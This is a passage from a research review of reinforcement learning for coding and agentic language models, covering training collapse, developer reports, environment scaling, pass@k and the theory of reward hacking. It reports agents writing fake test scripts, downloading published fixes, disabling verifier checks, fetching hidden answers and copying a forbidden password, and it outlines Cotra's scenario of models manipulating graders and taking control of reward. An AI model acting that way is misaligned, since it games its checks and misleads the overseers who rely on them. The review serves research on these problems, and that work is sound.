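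Frans and colleagues kept the ordinary rewards and applied hints only to turns that had failed. Without the extra rewards for following the rules, the agent learned them less reliably. Giving hints on every turn, including successful ones, lowered its coding performance in a test that required it to add a short poem to each turn.

Guidance can also cause a collapse. When Frans and colleagues gave it too much weight, entropy rose sharply, outputs became longer, and the success rate on coding tasks soon fell. This may be because the model with the hint and the model without it share parameters, so uncertainty in one can feed back into the other. Giving the guidance less weight avoided the collapse but slowed learning.

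Hints work only if the model can follow them. The experiments concerned style and format, and the coding success rate stayed at 33 per cent. The results therefore don't show that hints can help an agent fix bugs it has never been able to fix.

### Evidence from larger models

Large models can train without collapsing. Golubev and colleagues trained a coding agent with 72 billion weights, and its benchmark score nearly doubled during reinforcement learning. But most experiments that isolate a cause of collapse use models with 7 billion weights or fewer. For example, GRPO failed again on Sokoban when Li and colleagues used a 7B model.

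The Qwen Team, whose simulators have 35 billion and 397 billion weights, gives the closest report of an Echo Trap at a larger scale. The team initially cut each recorded trajectory into several training examples. Training quickly collapsed because these examples shared a long beginning, and using only one example per trajectory solved the problem. The team relates this to the Echo Trap, but the model was learning to predict an environment rather than act in one, and the repetition came from how the team prepared the data.

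Training that dropped attempts with void turns also worked for a 32B model, which reached 59.9 per cent on AIME 2024. Xue and colleagues compared training with and without this filter only at 7B, so the 32B run doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The measurements of search during training and of the harm from data far from the policy come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Targeted guidance has the strongest evidence at a larger scale, since its main experiments used a 30B model. Cursor, where several of the researchers work, also used a version of the method for its released model Composer 2.5, but Frans and colleagues give no separate results for that model.

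## What developers report from large training runs

Companies that release language models train them on far more tasks than researchers use in controlled experiments, and some publish technical reports on this outcome training. The reports mainly describe how a developer built a good model and seldom isolate the effect of one choice.

### From a pull request to a reward

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the whole training process, from raw code to trained agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a coding model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 80 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token, so it takes little compute to run.

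Some of its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers there submit bug fixes as pull requests, often with a new test. The Qwen Team split these requests into the code before the fix, the fix itself and the test. An agent then built a container, which packages the project with the software it needs, and wrote a script that had to distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code by running it. Some of these agents took shortcuts and wrote scripts that didn't really test anything, so the team filtered those out and trained a separate model to build environments better. Another agent removed ambiguous tasks and tests that didn't match the task.

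The team made further tasks by inserting bugs into projects that already ran in containers, using a language model or fixed rules. It kept a bug only if the project's own tests then failed and undoing the change made them pass again. The agent receives a written description of the problem but not the test files that expose it. This method produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages, but it excludes bugs that a project's tests miss, which are the ones most likely to reach users.

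*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), which documents a model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes a similar pipeline with over 10,000 environments built from real software issues. For these tasks, Zhipu extracts the tests that a correct fix should turn from failing to passing and the tests that should keep passing. The DeepChem task listed no tests that had to keep passing.

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team estimated the success rate on each task and removed tasks that were too easy, along with failures that looked like noise. This saves computation, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. Zhipu kept reasoning problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. The second condition is useful because a problem that no model can solve may have a wrong answer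 on file.

The Qwen Team runs its agents on MegaFlow. The agent and the project usually sit in neighbouring containers, so commands return quickly. When the attempt ends, a separate container runs the tests, and a final step turns their output into a result.

The reward depends on whether the agent completed the task. An attempt that exceeds the turn limit incurs a penalty, and a malformed tool call incurs a separate penalty that applies only to its own tokens. During training, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The reward did not discourage this growth because the turn penalty starts only at the limit, whereas Golubev and colleagues penalised every turn after the tenth. The team also had to block commands that combined a link to the project's repository with a network tool, because agents had learned to download the published fix.

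### Keeping the processors busy

Attempts at software tasks vary greatly in length. Suppose eight attempts run on eight machines. Seven finish in 10 minutes and the last takes an hour. If the model update waits for all eight, the machines work for 130 of the 480 available machine-minutes, or 27 per cent of the time.

Asynchronous training avoids this wait. At Zhipu, some processors generate attempts continuously while others update the model. An update starts once enough attempts have arrived, and the generating processors receive new weights after a fixed number of updates. More than 1,000 attempts can run at once. Each type of task, such as coding or web search, runs as a separate service with its own tools and reward, and a central program balances how many attempts each contributes.

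The system sends attempts to the training software as token IDs rather than text, because splitting the text into tokens again might divide a name like `get_shape` differently, and the probabilities recorded during the attempt would no longer match the tokens. The system also leaves out attempts in which the sandbox crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. If more than half of a group's attempts remain, it repeats some of them to replace the missing ones. Otherwise, it discards the group.

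Asynchronous training increases the mismatch between the data and the current policy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, drop tokens from the update when the ratio of their new probability to their old one is extreme. In their coding runs, they kept only tokens with ratios between 0.2 and 4. Zhipu used the same rule for GLM-5.

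Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, also replaces groups with a single attempt per task and a critic, so that no attempt waits for others. SAO updates the critic twice for each update of the agent. It keeps the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, fixed because they were the main source of instability. Zhipu later used SAO to train GLM-5.2. Others can't easily repeat the method, because the critic needs extensive training beforehand and, as Bai and colleagues point out, neither the pretrained critic nor the procedure for producing it is public.

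### Fitting a long attempt into the context

An agent that takes 130 turns produces a long transcript. The Qwen Team extended the amount of text its model can process from 32,768 tokens to 262,144 before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that accepts up to a million tokens. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The main part of this store takes 890 bytes per token in the new model, about a quarter as much as in its predecessor, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens.

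Zhipu instead shortens the transcript while the agent works. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, GLM-5 scored 55.3 per cent with the full history and 62.0 per cent when a short note replaced all but the five most recent tool outputs. The best score rose to 75.9 per cent when the whole tool history was also discarded each time it passed 32,000 tokens. These gains required no change to the weights, so a benchmark score can rise by 20 points for reasons unrelated to training.

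Training an agent on shortened histories can hurt its performance if it later works with full ones. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight agent that saw only its last three turns. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, it scored 22.6 per cent with the same short history but 9.4 per cent with the full one. An agent trained on full histories scored about 16 per cent either way. That second agent's tolerance for shortened histories fits Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.

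### How much reinforcement learning contributed

The table compares the three large models.

| Report | Environments | Training method | Long attempts | What the published gain includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | About 800,000 injected bugs, plus tasks from pull requests | Outcome reward with penalties for overlong attempts and malformed calls | 262,144 tokens of context | Extra training on code, fine-tuning, four specialist models and distillation |
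| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 from software issues, thousands of terminal tasks, search questions | Group-relative, asynchronous, with extreme tokens dropped | Extended context; older tool outputs removed during search | A larger model, new pretraining and several stages of reinforcement learning |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Automatically generated tasks and environments | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, as for DeepSeek-V4 | Up to a million tokens, with compressed storage | A new architecture, new pretraining and more training tasks |

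Qwen3-Coder-Next solves 70.6 to 71.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the software that connects it to its tools. Reinforcement learning on whole software tasks produced only one of the four specialist models behind that score. Before that reinforcement learning, the model had trained on trillions of tokens, including a much larger model's attempts at the same kind of synthetic task. The 800,000 synthetic tasks therefore supplied both examples to imitate and environments for trial and error.

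Comparing the finished model with Qwen3-Next, the general model it was developed from, doesn't separate these influences. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 69.6 to 83.1 per cent. The Qwen Team suggests that skill in reasoning about code carries over to mathematics, which may be right, but the additional training text also included mathematics. On the English version of FullStackBench, a coding benchmark, the score fell from 62.3 to 60.6 per cent.

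GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7 by about 20 per cent on average across eight benchmarks, but it also has roughly twice as many weights and a new attention design. Zhipu also reports that its slide-making agent raised the share of pages with the correct proportions from 40 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning on the best outputs. Proportions are easy to check automatically, so this is where one would expect a reward to work best.

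All three models end with distillation, in which a model learns from one or more teachers. In Zhipu's version, the model writes a response, and a checkpoint from an earlier stage sets the advantage of each token:

A = log(teacher's probability / model's probability)

The distillation stage gives the model a training signal for every token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the model gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69. This stage helps recover skills that later training has eroded. Because it uses no outcome reward, the released weights are not the result of reinforcement learning alone.

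DeepSeek states that its post-training introduced no new algorithm and that all the substantive changes were in the tasks, environments and scale. This suggests that a developer with a stable update rule may gain more from better tasks than from refining the rule further. The architecture and pretraining also changed, so this isn't a test of that idea.

In a cleaner comparison, Hou and colleagues started from a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model that solved 23.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Training it using GRPO with the new rule for extreme tokens raised this to 27.0 per cent, and using SAO instead raised it to 29.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and a smaller part from the choice of method. SAO's batches each held 128 different tasks, while GRPO's held eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so the greater variety of tasks in each batch may explain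 part of SAO's 2.8-point advantage.

Developers also choose which runs to write about, and the failures they publish are mostly ones they have fixed. Zhipu, for example, reports that a component with slightly random results ruined training within a few steps, until a deterministic version replaced it. Readers don't see how many runs a company abandoned or how many settings it tried first, so they can't tell how often the same recipe would work.

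### How many environments, and which ones

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly. Their system, Agent World Model, uses a language model to invent an application, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for it. The model then writes a database, tools for the agent, and code that compares the database before and after an attempt. The system produced 1,000 environments, averaging 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each. Wang and colleagues report a cost of about $57 per hundred samples.

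They trained agents with 4 billion weights on different numbers of these environments and tested them on benchmarks built by others. Training on ten environments made the agent much worse than no training, training on 100 made it substantially better, and training on 526 improved it further. The agent trained on ten probably did worse because it adapted to peculiarities of those applications.

But the number of tasks grew along with the number of environments. Ten environments contain at most 100 tasks, while the full run used 3,315, so the experiment can't separate the value of new applications from the value of more tasks. It also tested only three training-set sizes on one small model, which is too little to establish a general growth curve.

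A hundred environments can be enough for a larger model if they have the right difficulty. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight Qwen model on 100 command-line environments, generated from existing tasks in one of four ways. The table shows its success rate, in per cent, on two sets of command-line tasks.

| Training environments | tb-core | tb-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
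| None | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Same structure, new details | 43.2 | 24.1 |
| New tasks on related subjects | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Deeper or broader versions | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| Difficulty matched to the agent | 49.2 | 29.4 |

The last method estimates the agent's success rate p on each original task and chooses a change that should bring it close to one-half. It scores each option by

exp(−(p′ − 0.5)² / 0.08)

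where p′ is the predicted rate after the change. For a task with a success rate of 5 per cent, making it simpler should raise the rate to 30 per cent, which scores 0.61. Leaving the difficulty alone scores 0.08. The target of one-half suits GRPO, which needs groups with mixed results. The size of the predicted change is a fixed assumption, though, and the method's lead over the next-best recipe is only 2.4 points on one test and 2.1 on the other.

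Having more environments doesn't help equally on every test. Wang and colleagues compared Agent World Model, their set of 526 environments, with EnvScaler, which has 191. An 8-billion-weight agent scored 39.4 per cent on τ²-bench after training with EnvScaler and 33.5 after training with Agent World Model. On BFCLv3, which tests whether an agent calls software functions correctly, EnvScaler lowered the agent's score from 53.8 to 36.8, while Agent World Model raised it to 65.9. Wang and colleagues suspect that the existing tasks EnvScaler draws on overlap with τ²-bench. Their own environments also lack the conversations with customers that τ²-bench requires.

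The verifier mattered as much as the number of environments. Wang and colleagues compared three verifiers on the same environments, using the 4-billion-parameter agent, which scored 54.9 on BFCLv3 before training.

| Verifier | BFCLv3 score after training |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the transcript | 51.9 |
| Code checks the database and final answer | 55.7 |
| A language model reads both the transcript and the results of the code | 64.5 |

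Training with a judge that saw only the transcript made the model worse. Checking attempts with code alone was too rigid, because a fault in the environment could make a correct attempt look like a failure. When GPT-5.1 inspected 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74 and judged 14 per cent of the tasks impossible to complete.

During training, about 4 per cent of attempts ended in an environment error, and most of these errors resulted from something the agent did. This complicates Zhipu's practice of leaving crashed attempts out of the update. The practice avoids penalising the agent for crashes it didn't cause, but if developers can't reliably identify the cause of a crash, an agent may also go unpenalised for breaking its sandbox.

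In Agent World Model, an incorrectly formatted tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1, which had the side effect of encouraging agents to keep calling tools. The 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether an agent recognises when none of its tools fits.

Developers can also use a language model to simulate the environment. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, and the 4-billion-weight agent reached only 55.5 on BFCLv3. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team used a model trained specifically to simulate environments. It simulated about 4,000 of them, and the team reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone. The simulator can, for example, return only part of a search result, so that the agent has to look further. The two results suggest that the quality of the simulator matters, though the experiments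 also used different agents and tests.

It is still hard to say what makes a collection of environments varied. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but few for measuring diversity, complexity or realism. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions across their environments, but two environments with entirely different code, such as a bookshop and a shoe shop, can still teach the same skill.

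### New abilities or more reliable ones

An agent's success rate can rise because it solves tasks that were previously beyond it, or because it succeeds more often at tasks it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The true p is unknown, so researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate how many of the possible sets of k attempts contain at least one:

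pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 attempts and 2 successes, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820 = 45 per cent.

Suppose that before training, a model solves each task in a set 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves half of the tasks 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per task | Before training | After training |
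|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it at seven. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts, but their base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

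A loss of variety would explain this. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) describe in *Poly-EPO* how reinforcement learning quickly narrows a model's varied responses to a few that earn high rewards. If a model always tries the same approach, its second attempt adds little to its first.

Researchers at Nvidia responded with a longer run in *ProRL* (2025), training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on a broad mix of problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks the base model had handled worst. Short runs on familiar mathematics may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can add.

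Orney and colleagues instead changed the objective to score a set of responses by its average reward multiplied by the variety of its strategies. A failed response can therefore still receive a positive advantage if it uses a new strategy. This raised pass@k by up to 20 per cent on mathematics tests. The narrowing seems to depend at least partly on the usual objective, which scores every response separately.

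Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Part of a base model's success at large k may therefore be luck. Passing software tests by luck is harder, though weak tests make it easier.

This evidence comes mainly from single responses. For agents that take many steps, Wang and colleagues report success rates on τ²-bench with one and four attempts.

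| Agent | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@4 before | pass@4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 15.8 | 22.6 | 34.9 | 43.9 |
| 8 billion weights | 26.4 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| 14 billion weights | 36.7 | 39.0 | 55.4 | 57.2 |

Training still helped at four attempts. Its benefit shrank between one attempt and four for the two larger agents but grew for the smallest. At four attempts, training helped the 14-billion-weight agent solve about five more of the benchmark's 278 tasks. Four attempts are also too few to show whether an untrained model would overtake a trained one, since in the earlier example that would have happened only at seven.

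Bai and colleagues tested agents on mathematics with Python, allowing up to 16 attempts per problem. Their critic-based method's final lead over GRPO was 1.4 points with one attempt and 2.2 points at pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The choice of method can therefore affect how many problems an agent can solve at all, but comparing two trained agents doesn't show whether either gained abilities that its starting model lacked.

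Other results from Agent World Model suggest that training improved reliability. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-weight agent improved by 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls but by only 1.1 on those that needed the most. About a quarter of the training tasks remained unsolved throughout training, though they may not have been impossible. The two smaller agents made at most about 30 attempts per task on average, and an agent with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail 30 times in a row more than half the time.

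The experiments by Frans and colleagues are consistent with this, since ordinary rewards strengthened their agent's existing habits but did not teach it one it lacked.

A better test would give an untrained agent hundreds of attempts at long tasks, which is expensive. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so 256 attempts at each would take 128,000 sandbox runs per model.

Even then, the distinction becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a task has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the task about once in 28,500 attempts. If training raises that to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 13 per cent of the time. In a test with a few hundred attempts, this would almost certainly look like a new ability, although the agent could already perform every step before the training.

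## What theory says about optimising a flawed reward

A higher score does not always mean better work. In the DeepChem task, the intended goal is a dataset that reports its size correctly. The reward is the result of one test, minus a penalty for length. The agent's motive is whatever in the network makes it choose its commands, perhaps a habit of repairing faults, a habit of making tests pass, or an aim of scoring well. Formal results on reward hacking compare the goal with the reward but leave out motives, because they treat a policy only as a set of probabilities.

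### When a simplified reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward that training actually uses. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

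A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and training that raises the proxy can't lower the true reward. A pair is trivially unhackable if both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them values every policy equally.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because leaving out one of three equally valuable rooms can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

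This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean all three rooms with probability 1/6, otherwise none | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The comparison follows the general proof for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions gives a scale from 0 to 1, where a mixture's position is the probability of using the best policy. Cleaning only the kitchen is at 1/3 on the true reward's scale and 0 on the proxy's. Any mixture between those points, such as 1/6, has a lower true reward than cleaning only the kitchen but a higher proxy reward. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if every policy has the same position on both scales, in which case they rank all policies identically.

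Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that choose each action based only on the current state. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the available policies include all small variations of some policy, the only unhackable pairs are the uninteresting ones. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't change this, because those sets still include all small variations of some policy.

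A language model doesn't quite meet this condition. It has far fewer weights than there are possible contexts, so it can't vary its behaviour in each context independently. Skalse and colleagues show that a safe simplification exists for only some infinite sets of policies without this freedom. For finite sets, a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem for finite sets by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. But a developer can't use the theorem to find a safe proxy without knowing the true reward.

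The definition is also strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that make them so. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly for it, but that case is not a practical concern. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the trained policy will be good or catastrophic.

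*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is an agent that, before training, really fixes 20 per cent of bugs. If the policy that scores best on the tests fixes 35 per cent and fakes the rest, the proxy is not hackable in this sense, although a policy that faked less might fix more bugs and score lower. If the best-scoring policy really fixes only 10 per cent, the proxy is hackable under both definitions.

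A small error in the reward can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a reward that slightly confuses means with ends leads to very poor results. The bonus of 0.1 for each successful search, described earlier, confuses means with ends in this way.

### When more pressure starts to hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why true performance can rise and then fall during training. The paper represents each policy by its visit counts. The possible counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies identically. Below 90°, an agent that starts inside the solid and improves on one reward will at first improve on the other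 too.

Suppose a coding agent has 30 turns and spends each one idling, repairing the bug or fitting its code to the visible tests. The true reward is 1 for a turn of repair and 0 for any other turn. The proxy gives 0.8 for repair, 1 for fitting and 0 for idling, so the angle between the two rewards is about 71°. The steepest increase in the proxy comes from replacing every three idle turns with one turn of repair and two of fitting. Once no idle turns remain, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing repair with fitting.

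| Stage | Idle | Repair | Fitting | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle turns left | 0 | 10 | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this geometry. If the angle is at most θ, training is safe as long as the proxy's rise per unit of change in the visit counts is at least sin θ times its maximum rate. For 71°, the threshold is 95 per cent of the maximum. In the example, the proxy rises at its maximum rate until the idle turns run out and at 19 per cent of that rate afterwards, so the rule stops training when they run out, which is the best point on the path.

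The researchers tested the theory on 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, random rewards and settings. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of them, and the falls were less severe when the agent was short-sighted. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it must be safe for every true reward within the angle. The 19.3 per cent depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it doesn't predict how often a real test suite will cause a fall. Nobody can compute exact visit counts for a language model, and a developer who underestimates the angle loses the stopping rule's guarantee.

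There are patterns to look for besides a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an exploit may be present from the start, or may raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

### Preference models and tests

Preference models show the same curve. Karwowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained a reward model to imitate a "gold standard" reward and then optimised a language model against the imitation. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, but it fell less sharply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too, and recommend checking any policy trained on them before using it.

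However, reward models and unit tests make different kinds of errors. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from text like its training data, which is one reason for the KL penalty. A unit test that accepts a certain faulty patch will accept it throughout training, so keeping the policy close to its starting point helps only by making that patch rarer. But a developer can read a test, find the gap and fix it, which is much harder with a neural network.

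Random errors do less damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a verifier that accepts a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of wrong ones. The agent improves if TPR − FPR is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. With a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the agent would therefore still improve, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier.

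The noise model assumes that errors are independent, but *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points to evidence that systematic errors can stall training or make it collapse. As the model predicts, training on weak test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) did not increase the overall share of wrong programs that passed. But close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. An average over all tasks can hide a few where a shortcut is reliably rewarded.

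### What longer tasks add

A preference model scores finished text, but a coding agent works on the same files that the verifier will later build and run, so it can change what the verifier measures. Preventing the agent from writing to the verifier does not always make the reward reliable. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two cases from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks, in which this protection was in place. In one, the agent's submitted source code disabled a check that the verifier relied on, and the run received full reward. In the other, the agent downloaded the hidden answers.

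The verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. They rebuild the program from source, run it without permission to write the reward file, and stop the agent's processes before computing the score. For a task that asks for a Lua interpreter, they include test programs that should end in an error. Without these, an interpreter that ignored every failed check could pass by running each program to the end.

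More tools also give the developer more to check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) assumes that every tool adds something to evaluate, and so does a fixed share of pairs of tools. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 20 tools create 210. Even if the developer doubles the number of checks from 22 to 44, coverage falls from 40 per cent to 21 per cent. The argument depends on each item needing its own check, but a single rule that cuts off network access covers many combinations at once.

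Long tasks also let a later reward reinforce an earlier harmful step. Suppose an agent copies a password it was told not to use, and this raises its chance of passing the test from 5 to 60 per cent. An accurate critic would credit that step with the whole increase, since the reward doesn't penalise the harm. *MONA* (2025) calls a strategy that depends on several such steps multi-step reward hacking, and proposes short-horizon training as a remedy.

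Shortcuts can also take less work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempted exploits used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest work on the same task, even though some took more than 30 steps. None earned any reward. If one did, a length penalty like that of Golubev and colleagues would strengthen the incentive to use it, because a short exploit would earn more than a long honest fix.

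Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to seek power in most MDPs and for most reward functions. For example, an agent might choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that lets it pick among three others. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the best outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. Administrator access can similarly help a coding agent with almost any task by giving it more outcomes to choose from. But the theorem concerns optimal policies, and a trained agent learns to seek access only if it tries doing so and gains from it.

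### How training finds a shortcut

If an agent tries a shortcut once in 100 attempts on average, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%

*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) gives general formulas for how many attempts it takes to find a shortcut when each attempt has probability p of finding it. The expected wait is 1/p attempts, here 100, and ln(1/δ)/p attempts are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to δ. About 300 attempts therefore give a 95 per cent chance of finding this shortcut, and a large run makes that many within a few updates.

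GRPO reinforces a sampled shortcut only if it scores above the average for its group. If the shortcut passes and seven honest attempts fail, its advantage is +2.65. If six of the seven honest attempts also pass, its advantage falls to +0.38, and if all seven pass, it is zero. Shortcuts therefore gain most on tasks that the agent can't yet do honestly. A shortcut that passes 60 per cent of the time beats honest work that passes 5 per cent of the time, but loses to honest work that passes 70 per cent of the time.

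In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this arithmetic on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers defined a loophole's exposure as the rate at which the model writes it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per update, a loophole that the model writes 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per update. One written 0.5 per cent of the time and accepted 90 per cent of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times.

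The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In all 12 runs, the first loophole the model exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most often. Exposure didn't predict what happened later, because a loophole that the judge accepted more often could displace the first one.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the loopholes by fine-tuning the model on them. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 responses resembled any of the loopholes, and the model exploited none of them within 300 updates. Their model was also small and gave single answers. An agent that explores a sandbox may find flaws that a model answering a mathematics question never would.

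An agent rarely learns a behaviour from a single success. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the agent should switch to another. They counted the groups of attempts expected to contain at least one successful switch. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did.

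GRPO reinforces a shortcut in the same way as a legitimate skill such as switching tools. If an agent finds the shortcut in one attempt in 100, 7.7 per cent of groups of eight will contain it, so getting 35 such groups would take about 3,600 attempts. With groups of 64 it would take about 4,700, because a second use of the shortcut in the same group adds little. The figure of 35 changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size, so it is only a rough guide for large agents.

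In most runs, the agent learned to switch for all nine rules or for none. In one run, it learned to switch even on a rule whose alternative it had never tried during training. Training can thus reinforce a broader behaviour than the actions that earned the reward.

### Reward as a goal or as a shaper of habits

Cotra (2022) expects training to favour models that deliberately pursue reward. Cotra imagines a very capable model that is trained on many kinds of task, with human feedback and other measures of performance, and understands how its training works. Human graders make systematic mistakes. If they misjudge 2 per cent of tasks, a model that tells them what they want to hear earns more reward than an honest model on those tasks and no less on the others. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", and straightforward honesty can at best tie with it. Correcting individual mistakes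 changes which strategy earns the most reward, but it rewards honesty over manipulation only where the graders notice the difference.

Cotra's scenario assumes that this kind of training scales to transformative abilities. It also assumes that developers race ahead and take only basic precautions, which Cotra does not claim is true but adopts to see what would follow. In the scenario, as the model's work moves beyond what humans can understand, taking control of the reward becomes the most reliable way to get it. Cotra argues that most other motives would also lead the model to take control, because control brings security and resources too.

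In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects that reward is a signal that changes a network and need not become the network's goal. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already helping to produce the action. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

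The policy gradient fits this description. Its formula uses reward as a multiplier on changes to the weights, and doesn't require the model to represent reward. Turner also answers the argument that training selects for models that seek reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people want many other things. If reward always comes with a clean floor, training selects for cleaning as strongly as for seeking reward.

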